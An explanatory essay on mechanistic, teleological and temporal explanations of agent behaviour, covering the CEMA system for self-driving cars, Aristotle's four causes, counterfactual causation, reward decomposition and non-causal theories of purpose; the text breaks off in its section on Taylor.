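# Mechanistic, teleological and temporal explanations of agent behaviour

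## What the two kinds of explanation are

Mechanistic and teleological explanations are two ways of saying why an agent acted as it did. A mechanistic explanation cites what produced the behaviour, while a teleological explanation cites what the behaviour is for, such as a goal, a purpose or an effect on future reward. The distinction goes back to Aristotle. Researchers now also use it in explainable AI, where they build software that answers questions about the decisions of machines such as self-driving cars.

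*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of both kinds. A self-driving car is heading for its destination when another vehicle cuts in front of it and begins to slow down. The car changes lanes, and a passenger asks why. CEMA, the paper's explanation system, answers, "To decrease the time to reach the goal." The passenger then asks why changing lanes was faster, and CEMA answers, "Because the other vehicle is slower than us and is decelerating." The paper calls the first answer teleological and the second mechanistic. CEMA arrives at both by simulating other ways the drive could have gone.

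Strictly speaking, the passenger's follow-up is about why a lane change saves time, not about the lane change itself. The other vehicle's braking explains the difference in journey time, which in turn explains the steering. But the braking also helps explain the steering directly, since the car would have had little reason to change lanes if the vehicle ahead had kept up its speed. CEMA computes both kinds of explanation whenever someone asks why the car did something. One action therefore has two explanations that both seem correct, and it is not obvious how they are related.

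### The basic terms

An agent observes its surroundings and takes an action at each of a series of time steps. The ego agent is the one whose behaviour somebody wants to explain, here the passenger's car. It might observe the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, and its actions include braking and steering. Its policy is the rule, often a trained network, that gives the probability $p(a_t \mid o_{1:t})$ of each action $a_t$ at time $t$, given all observations $o_{1:t}$ up to then.

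Reward is the number that scores how well the agent does at each step. The car in the example has several reward components: the time it takes to reach its destination, how hard it accelerates forwards and sideways, whether it collides with anything, and whether it reaches the goal at all. An agent does not normally aim at the next bit of reward alone. It aims at expected return, the average total of future reward, with later reward usually counted for less:

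$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ means the average over the possible outcomes if the agent follows policy $\pi$. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward of 10 that arrives in ten steps adds about 6.0 to the return, and the same reward in twenty steps adds about 3.6. Discounting would therefore give an agent a reason to arrive sooner even if its designers had not scored journey time separately.

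Reinforcement learning is the usual way to get a policy with a high expected return. The agent tries actions and observes the rewards, which a learning algorithm uses to adjust the policy. The car in the example instead runs a planner called IGP2, which simulates many possible continuations of the drive before each decision and picks the manoeuvres that score best.

The last term, counterfactual, means a statement about, or a simulation of, what would have happened had something been different. The kind of explanation a counterfactual supports depends on what is changed. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that stops for pedestrians. If nobody had been crossing, the car would have driven on. This counterfactual supports a mechanistic explanation because it shows what the stop depended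 on. One that changes the car's own action, such as "if the car had not stopped, it would have hit the pedestrians", supports a teleological explanation because it shows what the stop achieved.

A single simulation can support both kinds of explanation. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes AXIS, a system in which a language model sends queries to a driving simulator. A query can remove a vehicle or test what would happen if vehicle 1 turned at time step 40. The simulator returns the vehicles' new behaviour and the ego car's rewards. The behaviour can be used in a mechanistic explanation and the rewards in a teleological one.

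### Aristotle's four causes

Aristotle held that the question "why?" has four kinds of answer, known as the four causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Causality* illustrates them with the making of a bronze statue. The material cause is what the statue is made out of, the bronze. The formal cause is what the statue is, its shape. The efficient cause is where the change comes from. Aristotle picks the art of bronze-casting over the individual artisan, because we learn from the art which steps turn bronze into a statue. The final cause is what the work is for, in this case the statue that the artisan makes a mould, melts the bronze and pours it to produce. One thing can have several of these causes at once, so an efficient cause does not compete with a final cause.

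Modern writers often use "mechanistic" to mean efficient and "teleological" to mean final. Miller (2017) does so in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, which surveys work on explanation in philosophy and psychology for AI researchers. Gyevnar and colleagues keep efficient and final causes but drop material and formal ones, arguing that these stay constant in the systems they study. This seems right for a single drive. The car has the same parts and runs the same planner before and after the other vehicle brakes, so neither can explain why its behaviour changes. The argument is weaker for comparisons between cars. If one maker's car changes lanes and another's waits, in identical traffic and with the same destination, the difference probably lies in their programs rather than in other agents' actions.

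Two features of Aristotle's account carry over to machines. First, final causes do not require a mind. His explanation of the statue works without mentioning what the artisan believes or wants, and he used it as a model for natural processes such as the growth of teeth. Second, not every result of a process is its purpose. Aristotle considers an opponent who argues that rain may nourish the corn without falling for the sake of the corn, and that teeth may also be useful by coincidence. He replies that front teeth regularly grow sharp and back teeth broad, just as the animal needs them, and that coincidence cannot explain a regular connection. The distinction between result and purpose also applies to the car, which wears its tyres a little when it changes lanes but does not change lanes in order to wear them.

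### Two meanings of "mechanistic"

Gyevnar and colleagues define a mechanistic explanation in terms of the actions of other agents near the ego vehicle, so in the lane-change example it is about the traffic. But a much larger literature uses "mechanistic" to refer to what goes on inside a neural network.

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces that usage. The researcher Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his work on the circuits inside image-recognition networks from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a network's output. The paper identifies four current senses of the term. The strictest covers research that discovers causal mechanisms in the intermediate representations between a network's input and output. A looser sense covers any study of a model's internals, and the other two refer to a community of researchers more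 than to a method. The paper's example of the strict sense is a language model that reads "ABABA" and predicts "B". Part of the explanation is a pair of components called attention heads, which together find an earlier "A" and look up what came after it.

An explanation that cites the parts and computations inside the agent can be called an "explanation by inner workings". CEMA's mechanistic explanations are not mechanistic by Saphra and Wiegreffe's strict definition, which excludes methods that only compare inputs with outputs, because CEMA does not use the planner's internals. This was a deliberate choice, based on the view that it is often infeasible to explain a complex model by examining its internals.

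The two meanings are easy to confuse because single papers use both. In 2025 Gyevnar and colleagues widened their definition of "mechanistic" to anything of the form "x happened because y happened", such as a car stopping because it has run out of fuel. They also write that explainable AI usually offers mechanistic explanations, which they describe there as including the mathematics and logic of the decision process along with outside conditions. But to get mechanistic explanations from volunteers, they asked how the car "was influenced in the scenario", which directs people to the traffic.

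Readers who confuse the meanings of "mechanistic" will misunderstand both literatures. For example, if the claim that CEMA gives correct mechanistic explanations is read as a claim about inner workings, it suggests that someone has checked how the car reaches its decisions, and nobody has. Two cars with quite different software could react identically in every simulated drive, and they would then get identical explanations. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls an explanation behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match what the model computes. Evidence from simulated traffic can support only behavioural faithfulness.

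The opposite mistake is to treat a result about circuits as an answer to the passenger's question. A full account of the network's computations might mention the other vehicle only as a pattern of numbers in the input. If an experiment finds that people care less for mechanistic explanations than for teleological ones, where "mechanistic" meant "because the other car braked", the result doesn't show whether engineers need to understand circuits.

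Mechanistic explanations, in either sense of the word, can still involve purposes. When the passenger in a longer version of the dialogue asks why the other vehicle will be slower, CEMA's explanation is that it will decelerate and turn right. The planner predicts this by inferring where the other driver is going, so a mechanistic explanation of one car's behaviour depends on a guess about another driver's goal. Explanations of a neural network's internals can also involve goals. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels for studying any information-processing machine: what the computation is for and why it suits the task, which algorithm carries it out, and how the hardware realises the algorithm. For a neural network, researchers already have the lowest level in full, down to every weight. In Aristotle's terms, Ayonrinde and Jaburi say, we know all the network's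 material and formal causes and still do not understand it. They look for explanations at the upper two levels, the higher of which concerns a goal.

### The puzzle of explaining by the future

The car has not yet saved any time when it begins to steer. In the formal set-up of Gyevnar and colleagues, the agent receives its reward only when it reaches its goal, so the reward also lies in the future. Causes come before their effects, so how can a future reward explain what the car does now?

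Philosophers of biology call this the problem of backwards causation. Justin Garson uses the example of a kidney, which has to be in the body before it can filter blood. How, then, can filtering blood explain why it is there? According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), the biologist Ernst Mayr counted backwards causation among four reasons why talk of purposes remains controversial in biology. The others were that such talk seems to require a special life force, to attribute minds to things that have none, and to be incompatible with mechanistic explanation. Mayr traced the supposed incompatibility to the life force and backwards causation. If he was right, explanations by purpose that involve neither are compatible with mechanism.

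The reward that the car later collects cannot explain why it changed lanes, even though the reward usually arrives. Suppose an accident closes the road half a minute after the lane change, and the car gets in late. "To get there sooner" is still the right answer to the passenger's question. The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2015) makes the general point that when something interferes and an action fails, its end still explains why the agent undertook it, and no causation runs backwards.

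There are four main proposals for how a goal can explain an agent's behaviour. The first is that the agent represents expected reward, and this representation exists before the action and causes it. The second is that a purpose explains an action by showing what the action is for, without causing it. The third is that reward the agent received in training shaped the policy that now produces the behaviour. The fourth is that the goal is part of a model that an observer uses because it predicts the agent well, regardless of the agent's internal workings.

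How natural each proposal looks depends partly on the agent. IGP2 scores possible futures before every decision, so it contains an estimate of reward that one can point to. A trained network may instead turn observations into actions without estimating reward, and all the reward it received may lie in the past.

### The contrast in a why-question

Part of the difficulty comes from the question itself. According to most of the literature Miller surveys, a why-question always has the form "Why P rather than Q?", even when the speaker mentions only P. P is the event that happened, called the fact, and Q is an event that didn't happen, called the foil. "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" might mean "rather than leave it closed", "rather than open the window", or "rather than let Michael open it". "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a poor one if the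 foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that equally well. A good answer has to cite something that makes a difference between the fact and the foil.

In the lane-change example, a teleological answer fits the question of why the car changed lanes rather than staying where it was. The traffic up to that point is common to both options, but staying would have made the journey longer. CEMA gives essentially this answer when the passenger asks, "Why aren't you going straight?" A mechanistic answer fits the question of why the car changed lanes at that moment rather than ten seconds earlier. The car had the same destination and the same way of scoring a journey ten seconds earlier, but the traffic changed when the other vehicle cut in and braked. It is also true that changing lanes ten seconds earlier would have saved no time, but that doesn't explain why it saves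 time now.

"Why now rather than earlier?" compares the lane change with a moment that really happened, so one can look up what was different then. In "Why now rather than later?", the later lane change is only a possibility. Miller's *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) makes this distinction in general terms, between asking why P occurred rather than some hypothetical Q ("Why P rather than Q?") and asking why P occurred this time when Q occurred on some other actual occasion ("Why P but Q?"). When the foil is a hypothetical later lane change, the word "now" does not determine the kind of explanation, and the answer may be teleological (waiting behind a braking vehicle would lose time) or mechanistic (a van is coming up in the next lane and will close the gap).

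Questions can also contrast two agents. The philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber, whose classification Miller reports, distinguish questions about why an object has one property rather than another, why it has different properties at different times, and why two objects differ. If the passenger asks why this car changed lanes while the car behind it didn't, the answer might be teleological, for example that the car behind is turning right at the junction. It might equally be that the car behind runs a more cautious program, in which case only a mechanistic explanation would answer the question.

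So the contrast, if known, often settles which kind of answer fits. People tend to leave it unsaid, and an explanation system has to work it out or guess. CEMA avoids the problem because each question was coded by hand. The paper counts it as a success that "Why will you change lanes?" and "Why aren't you going straight?" get consistent answers. But the answer about journey time would not address the question of a passenger who meant "rather than a moment ago".

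Van Bouwel and Weber also deny that every why-question has a foil. They argue that some people are simply curious how a fact came about and want an unbroken causal chain. For the lane change, that chain would run from the other vehicle's braking, through the planner's scoring of the alternatives, to the movement of the wheel, with no contrast to single out one link. Even without a foil, "why" can mean two things. Miller reports that the philosopher Daniel Dennett separates "how come?" from "what for?". Only "how come?" applies to the roundness of planets, which is due to physics alone, but "what for?" also applies to ball bearings, because a designer made them round for a reason. Both questions apply to a self-driving car's lane change, so a passenger who asks only "why?" has not specified which one they mean.

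## The view that both are causal explanations

On one view, "how come?" and "what for?" are both questions about causes, and their answers differ only in the causes given. Gyevnar (2024) describes CEMA in these terms in *Building Trustworthy Human-Centric Autonomous Systems Via Explanations*, as a system that measures the effect size of "both intrinsic teleological and extrinsic mechanistic causes". The intrinsic causes are the ego agent's rewards, and the extrinsic ones are the actions of the agents around it.

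The case for this view is strongest for a car that plans. Its planner scores the options before the car steers, so the lane change depends on both the traffic and the scoring. The car would have stayed in its lane if the vehicle ahead had kept up its speed, or if the designers had given journey time no weight and the traffic had been the same. Both the traffic and the scoring therefore pass the same test for being a cause, and neither would have been enough alone.

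This also removes the puzzle of how a future event could explain a present action. "To get there sooner" becomes shorthand for two facts that hold before the wheel turns: the planner has predicted an earlier arrival, and it scores earlier arrivals higher. The philosopher Donald Davidson similarly claimed that people's reasons for acting are causes of what they do.

Goals can have causes too. Khan (2022), in *Behaviour Explanation via Causal Analysis of Mental States*, formalises this in logic, using rescue drones as an example. Each drone has a ranked list of goals, such as reaching its destination and visiting a certain place on the way. Some messages from a controller change what the drone knows, while requests give it new goals. In Khan's framework, a request can be a cause of a later flight because it produced the goal behind it. The explanations "the controller asked it to" and "to reach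 the destination" then refer to two steps in the same causal chain.

### Causes as difference-makers

The test in the lane-change example comes from the counterfactual theory of causation, which David Lewis put into its best-known modern form in 1973. Roughly, "C caused E" means that if C had not happened, E would not have happened. To check this, one considers the possible worlds most like the actual world in which C did not happen. If E does not happen in those worlds, C caused it.

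*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that whether a counterfactual is true can depend on which worlds count as close, and that X can depend on Y in one causal model but not in another. For a simulated drive, someone has to decide how far back to rewind and what may then vary, and the explanation can change with those decisions.

The simple definition also fails when a backup cause would have produced the same effect. Suppose that roadworks around the next bend would have forced the car to change lanes anyway. The lane change would then have happened even without the braking, so the simple test says that the braking was not a cause, although it plainly was. As Khan explains, Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl deal with this problem, called preemption, by running the test only under chosen conditions that suspend some of the model's mechanisms. In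 this example, one would remove the effect of the roadworks and then ask whether the lane change depended on the braking. Not everyone thinks such repairs are worth making. *Counterfactual Simulation in Causal Cognition*, which applies a single simulation model to both physical events and people's actions, cites scholars who argue that causation can be understood without counterfactuals.

Under the counterfactual definition, an event has far too many causes to list in a short answer. For example, the car would not have changed lanes if nobody had built it, or if the passenger had stayed at home. Choosing the few causes worth citing is called causal selection, and it requires more than the counterfactual definition.

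### How people select causes

*Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection* (Quillien and Lucas, 2023) proposes the Counterfactual Effect Size Model, a theory of how people choose which of an event's causes to cite. In one of its examples, lightning strikes a dead tree and the forest burns. People blame the lightning rather than the oxygen, even though removing either would have prevented the fire. A single counterfactual therefore cannot separate the two. The difference appears only across many imagined versions of the day, because oxygen is present whether or not there is a fire, whereas fires tend to come with lightning.

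According to the model, people first imagine alternatives that are both likely in general and close to what actually happened. They then judge C to be a cause of E to the extent that C and E are correlated across those alternatives. The sampling step comes from earlier work by Lucas and Kemp, in *A unified theory of counterfactual reasoning*. For each basic variable $X$, the imagined world copies the actual value with probability $s$, and otherwise gets a fresh value drawn according to the ordinary odds:

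$$SP(X=x) = s\,\delta(x) + (1-s)\Pr(x)$$

$SP$ is the probability that $X$ takes the value $x$ in an imagined world, and $\delta(x)$ is 1 if $x$ is the actual value and 0 otherwise. The stability parameter $s$ controls how closely the imagined worlds resemble the real one. In the experiments, a value of 0.73 fits people's judgments best.

Suppose Alice draws one ball from each of two boxes. The first holds one green ball and nine black ones, and the second holds four blue balls and six black ones. She wins only if both balls are coloured, and she draws the green ball and a blue one. With $s = 0.73$, she draws green in about 76% of the imagined rounds ($0.73 + 0.27 \times 0.1$) and blue in about 84%. The correlation with winning is about 0.75 for the green ball and 0.58 for the blue one, so the model predicts that people will give more credit to the green ball, which was the less likely draw.

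Quillien and Lucas tested whether the actual outcome matters in the way the formula implies. Participants saw a game with three urns of 20 balls, containing 1, 10 and 19 coloured balls, and a player needed to draw two coloured balls to win. When the player drew a coloured ball from every urn, participants gave the middle urn the most credit, 6.5 on a scale from 1 to 9, against 5.5 for the first urn and 5.1 for the third. This fits the model, because in many imagined rounds the player draws a coloured ball from the third urn but not from the first, so the result depends on the middle urn. In a second version, the player still won but drew a black ball from the third urn, and participants rated the first urn above the middle one, 7.7 to 6.4. Since the rules and odds were the same in both versions, the change in ratings suggests that people do imagine worlds centred on what happened.

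Another experiment compared the model with a rival that scores a cause by how necessary and how sufficient it was. The player needed three coloured balls from four urns and drew four, so no single draw was necessary. In this case the rival model predicts more credit for the likely draws, but the 37 participants gave more to the unlikely ones (6.45 against 5.35), as the Effect Size Model predicts. These experiments all concern wins in games of chance. They are good evidence about how people rank the causes of an outcome, but not about whether people pick out an agent's goals in the same way.

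### CEMA step by step

CEMA turns this model of human judgment into an algorithm. Earlier causal methods for explaining agents mostly start from a structural causal model, a graph of variables with an equation for how each depends on the others. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, counts five works that use causal models to explain what an agent's action leads to. Some use a model specified by hand, and others use one learned from data. Gyevnar and colleagues argue that such a graph suits traffic poorly, because it may grow too large to handle and may need to be recalculated often as the situation changes. To answer a passenger's question about an action, CEMA needs only a program that can simulate how all the agents are likely to carry on from a given moment.

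1. It rolls the recorded drive back to a time step $\tau$, early enough to erase the action.
2. It simulates the drive forward from $\tau$ a total of $K$ times. The other drivers' goals and routes vary from one simulation to the next, according to the probabilities that the planner assigns to them.
3. For each simulation it records $y$, which is 1 if the action occurs and 0 if not, and the ego's reward vector $r$. The vector has a separate entry for each reward component.
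4. For the mechanistic answer, it cuts each simulation into time slices and describes each slice by yes-or-no features, such as "vehicle 1 decelerates" or "vehicle 1 is slower than the ego". It then fits a classifier that predicts $y$ from the features, and ranks them by their weights. The classifier is logistic regression, in which a feature's weight shows how much it raises or lowers the odds of the action.
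5. For the teleological answer, it subtracts the mean reward vector of the simulations without the action from that of the simulations with it, $\mathbb{E}[r \mid y=1] - \mathbb{E}[r \mid y=0]$, and ranks the components by the size of the difference.

CEMA runs two sets of simulations because the teleological and mechanistic answers need different rollback points. For the teleological answer, the rollback point $\tau$ is just before the action, because the planner's reward depends only on what the ego does from then on. By then the other vehicle has already cut in, so the cut-in would be in the history of every simulation that started there. Because it would never vary, it could not correlate with the ego's action, and CEMA would fail to identify one of the main causes. For the mechanistic answer, CEMA therefore goes back to the start of the ego's previous action, two to five seconds earlier,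 so that the other vehicle cuts in during some simulations but not others.

The time slices also help CEMA detect causes whose effects could cancel out over the whole drive. For example, a vehicle that speeds up and then brakes may make the ego more likely to change lanes at one moment and less likely at another. In the driving tests, CEMA uses two slices, one before the queried action begins and one after.

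### An invented example

The following numbers are invented, and for simplicity both answers use the same 100 simulations. Car 1, driving ahead of the ego, slows down in 50 of them.

| | Ego changes lanes | Ego stays |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1 slows | 45 simulations, 20 s | 5 simulations, 30 s |
| Car 1 keeps its speed | 5 simulations, 18 s | 45 simulations, 24 s |

For the mechanistic answer, the correlation between car 1 slowing and the ego changing lanes is

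$$\frac{45 \times 45 - 5 \times 5}{50 \times 50} = 0.8$$

This correlation is high, so the answer is "because car 1 is slowing down". If the features also included the colour of car 1, the correlation for colour would be close to zero, so colour would not appear in the explanation.

For the teleological answer, the mean journey time is $(45 \times 20 + 5 \times 18)/50 = 19.8$ seconds with the lane change and $(5 \times 30 + 45 \times 24)/50 = 24.6$ seconds without it. The answer is therefore "it saves 4.8 seconds". This is less than the change saves in either kind of traffic (10 seconds or 6), because most of the lane changes happen when car 1 is slow.

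CEMA itself uses regression weights rather than correlations, and the two can behave differently. The odds of a lane change here are 9 to 1 if car 1 slows and 1 to 9 if it doesn't, which gives a weight of $\ln 81$, or about 4.4. Suppose car 1 slowed in only 10 simulations out of 100 and the ego responded to it as before. The correlation would fall to about 0.62, but the weight would stay at 4.4, because the weight measures how strongly the ego responds to car 1, while the correlation also depends on how often car 1 slows.

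### The computational tests

Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA in four driving scenarios, with $K = 100$. The first is the lane change. In the second, the ego turns right at a junction without waiting, because a vehicle that stopped to let oncoming traffic pass has left a gap. In the third, the ego enters a roundabout early because another car's lane change shows that the other car is about to leave. In the fourth, the ego merges in front of a vehicle that has stopped to let it in.

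CEMA's answers agreed with expert explanations in all four scenarios. For the lane change, CEMA found that shorter journey time was the largest teleological cause. The mechanistic causes included the other vehicle cutting in during the earlier slice and slowing down during the later one. In the merging scenario, CEMA ranked the stopped vehicle first but also identified the car at the head of the queue. If that car had moved, the queue would have moved too and the gap would have closed. The expert explanations come from the paper that introduced the planner, which shares two authors with CEMA's paper. The agreement therefore shows that CEMA recovers what the planner's designers believe about it, which is a reasonable but not independent check of correctness.

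The team then added irrelevant traffic. With 20 vehicles and 180 features in the lane-change scenario, most of which had no influence on the ego vehicle, CEMA still found the original causes. It also did so in the junction and merging scenarios with 16 vehicles each. The roundabout had little room for more vehicles.

To test the effect of sample size, the team drew between 5 and 100 simulations, 50 times for each size, and recomputed the weights. CEMA identified the right causes even from small samples, and larger samples made the ranking clearer.

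The remaining test was of prediction error. The planner assigns probability $\theta_i$ to each of the $d$ things another driver might do, and the team blurred these predictions with the formula

$$\phi_i = \frac{\theta_i + \alpha}{1 + d\alpha}$$

where a larger $\alpha$ pushes all the probabilities towards equality. If a driver has three possible routes with probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, then $\alpha = 0.1$ turns them into about 0.77, 0.14 and 0.09. At the largest value tested, about 32, each route gets roughly a third. The weights barely changed over this range, which the paper counts as robustness.

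Some of that stability probably comes from using regression weights, which are insensitive to how often a cause occurs. This is an advantage if the planner's forecasts are poor. But it also means that CEMA departs from the psychological model it builds on, the Effect Size Model, in which the probability of a cause strongly affects how much credit people give it. Under that model, the weight given to a braking vehicle would depend on how unusual the braking was, whereas CEMA would give nearly the same weight to common and unusual braking.

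### Causes of the action and effects of the action

The mechanistic half of CEMA's calculation treats the traffic as a candidate cause of the lane change, while the teleological half treats the lane change as the cause and the journey time as the outcome. Gyevnar and colleagues take the subtraction from randomised trials, where researchers compare the average result for people who had a treatment with the average for people who did not. The subtraction measures what the lane change brings about, so how does it explain why the lane change happened?

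Simulation alone cannot show which differences explain the action. If CEMA also tracked tyre wear, it would find a difference there too. But only the saved time explains the action, because the planner does not consider tyre wear when it chooses. CEMA gets this information from outside the simulations, since it compares the rewards on the planner's own list.

A defender of the causal view has a good reply for the planner IGP2, which, like CEMA, scores its options by simulation, sampling goals and routes for the other vehicles. When CEMA finds that lane changes save time, it approximately recovers a quantity that the planner computed before it steered, and that quantity caused the lane change. The reply would not work for an agent that never estimates reward, because CEMA could still report that the action tends to save time even if nothing inside the agent corresponded to this.

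Mechanistic answers need the same reply. In the longer dialogue, CEMA cites the other vehicle's coming right turn. The turn happens after the ego starts to steer, so, like the saved time, it cannot cause the steering, but the planner's prediction of the turn can. Mechanistic answers may therefore refer to future events, as teleological ones do, and in both cases the answer mentions the event in place of an earlier prediction of it. This is perhaps the best evidence for treating the two alike.

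But CEMA varies what the other drivers do and keeps the ego's scoring the same in all $K$ simulations, so it does not test reward as a cause in the way it tests traffic. Testing reward would require changing the scoring, for example by giving journey time no weight, and seeing whether the lane change disappears.

### Reward decomposition

A similar comparison of rewards can explain an agent that acts alone. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, start from agents that learn Q-values. The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy afterwards. The agent picks the action with the highest Q-value, but a single number does not show whether it swerved to reach the goal sooner or to avoid a crash. Reward decomposition splits the number by type of reward:

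$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

The reward difference explanation for preferring action $a_1$ to $a_2$ is the list of differences $\Delta_c = Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2)$, one for each type of reward. This resembles CEMA's subtraction, but it compares the two actions from the same state. The differences also share a scale, since they add up to the agent's total preference. CEMA ranks its components by size with no guarantee that a second of journey time is comparable to a unit of acceleration.

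A minimal sufficient explanation shortens the list of reasons, which gets long when there are many types of reward. In an invented example, changing lanes beats staying by 5 points on journey time, 3 on smooth braking and 1 on the chance of reaching the goal, but loses 5.5 on sideways acceleration and 0.5 on collision risk. The disadvantages total 6. The smallest set of advantages that outweighs them is journey time plus smooth braking, which total 8. The explanation also includes the smallest set of disadvantages that makes both of these advantages necessary. Sideways acceleration is enough, because its 5.5 points outweigh the 5 for journey time alone. The passenger hears that a faster journey and gentler braking made up for a sharper swerve, but doesn't hear about collision risk or the chance of reaching the goal.

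This works only if the learning algorithm estimates the components correctly. An earlier method, HRA, trains each component separately, as if the agent would from then on pursue only that type of reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead update every component assuming that the agent will next take the action that is best overall. They proved that these estimates converge to the correct values when the agent stores them in a table.

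In one experiment, an HRA agent in a small grid world stood directly below a treasure and kept walking into a wall instead of stepping up to collect it. The decomposition showed that the "gold" component predicted the agent could still pick up gold elsewhere if it put off collecting the treasure, which would end the episode. It never picked up any. Future reward cannot explain this behaviour, because there was none, but the agent's estimate of future reward can, as the causal view implies.

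The same analysis of a simulated lunar lander found that bonus rewards, which designers add to speed up learning, determined nearly all of a well-trained agent's decisions. Even close to the ground, where one would expect the crash penalty to matter most, the agent chose actions based on its speed and distance from the landing pad. Saying that it acted "to avoid crashing" would therefore have been plausible but mostly wrong.

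Reward decomposition has become the usual way to explain an action by its reward, and Saulières finds it in eight of the ten works that give such explanations. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends it to actor-critic methods, which train a policy using a separate estimate of expected return. This extension somewhat weakens the causal reading, because a trained actor-critic policy can run without the estimates used to train it, whereas an agent that compares Q-values uses them to choose each action.

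### What newer causal methods add

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) separates questions that CEMA's two categories combine. It distinguishes between explaining an agent's behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour, and the agent's predictions of those outcomes. It explains each by the features of the situation that the agent observes, such as its own speed. Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the credit among these features. A feature's share is its average contribution over every order in which the features could be added. For example, in a parliament where two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2, any two parties make a majority, so each of the three gets a third of the credit for passing a law.

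In the lane-change example, the speed of the vehicle ahead might strongly influence which lane the car chooses but have little influence on when it arrives, because the car avoids that vehicle by changing lanes. Beechey and colleagues argue that earlier uses of Shapley values for such agents often mixed up these questions and did not explain outcomes at all. The passenger's follow-up question, "Why was changing lanes faster?", also fits their scheme, since it is a request to explain an outcome and the answer is about traffic. The scheme does not answer "what for?", since it treats reward only as something to explain.

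Other additions concern the choice and use of simulations. AXIS has a language model choose which counterfactuals to run. Ruggeri, Russo and Inam (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, explain an action by the sequence of outcomes expected to follow it rather than by a single total. In psychology, *Assessing alternative models of counterfactual reasoning* (2026) tests models of human judgment on a realistic situation with uncertain effects and both near and remote causes. This situation is closer to traffic than drawing balls from urns is. A new model, the Exogenous Sampler, did as well as the leading ones and specifies the mental steps people might take to reach their judgments, though all the models had shortcomings.

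*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard for the simulations. World models are learned simulators that predict how a scene will develop. To use them for counterfactuals, one should first infer the hidden circumstances of the actual case, then change the decision and run the model forward under those same circumstances. If the hidden circumstances differ between two simulations, the comparison no longer isolates the effect of the decision. According to the roadmap, without a sound estimate of these circumstances, a supposed counterfactual is "only conditional generation with causal language attached".

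CEMA meets this standard only in part. All its simulations share the recorded drive up to the rollback point, and the planner infers the other drivers' likely goals from that recording. But CEMA then samples those goals again for each simulation. If the driver ahead was planning to turn right, that driver still goes straight on in some simulations, even if the recording continues past the rollback point and shows the turn. CEMA therefore estimates what tends to happen from a situation like this one, as the Effect Size Model requires, rather than what would have happened with these particular drivers. That may satisfy a passenger who asks why the car changed lanes, but an investigator who wants to know whether staying in lane would have prevented a particular collision needs to know what would have happened with the drivers involved.

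## The view that purposes explain without being causes

Some philosophers deny that explanations by purpose are causal. On their view, "it changed lanes to save time" gives the goal of the lane change, and a goal can explain an action without causing it. The sentence is not shorthand for an earlier prediction that made the car steer. Many philosophers held some version of this view until 1963, when Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" appeared. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, Davidson was mainly responsible for making the causal view dominant. Scott Sehon has since defended the older view in detail.

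### How a purpose explains

The basic form of such an explanation is "A did B in order to G". In *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation*, a critical study of Sehon's book *Teleological Realism* (2005), Stoutland discusses the example of Joan, who goes to the kitchen to get a glass of wine. People might say that she went because she wanted wine, which makes it sound as if the desire drove her there. Sehon holds that she went in order to satisfy the desire, which enters the explanation only as part of her goal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* (2002), George Wilson defended a similar view in 1989, treating a want as an indication of the goal at which the agent directed the action, not as a cause of it.

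This view avoids the puzzle of how the future can explain the present. The wine does not have to act backwards in time on Joan, because on this view it does not cause her behaviour. The explanation instead shows that her behaviour makes sense. Sehon gives two principles for this: agents act in ways that are appropriate for achieving their goals, and their goals are of value, both given their circumstances, knowledge, beliefs and desires. To explain an action, one looks for the goal that the action serves best and that is the most valuable thing it could achieve.

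The goal must also fit everything else we know about the agent. *Actions, Reason Explanations, and Values* (Löhrer 2016), which defends Sehon's account, gives the example of Sally, who presses the cancel key on her laptop and deletes a philosophy paper that is due immediately. Pressing the key is an excellent way to delete the file, but Sally cares about the paper and doesn't usually act on impulse, so deleting it on purpose would make no sense. If she thought the key would save the file, her behaviour is an understandable mistake.

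Stoutland objects that a reason for acting need not be a goal. Someone who waves back at a friend across the street is responding to the friend's wave, and may not be trying to achieve anything by it. Calling the movement "waving" already describes what the person intends, but the friend's wave explains it. The mechanistic explanation "The vehicle ahead braked" has the same form, and it also states what made changing lanes sensible. If Stoutland is right, an explanation can give an agent's reason without citing a goal, and the distinction between mechanistic and teleological explanations doesn't match the one between causes and reasons.

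### Taylor and von Wright

Taylor's *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964) gave an earlier, weaker defence of the non-causal view. It attacked behaviourism in psychology and argued that understanding people requires considering their purposes, plans and goals. Taylor ended up claiming that reasons produce actions by a "non-causal bringing about", but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, neither he nor anyone else explained how bringing something about could fail to be causal.

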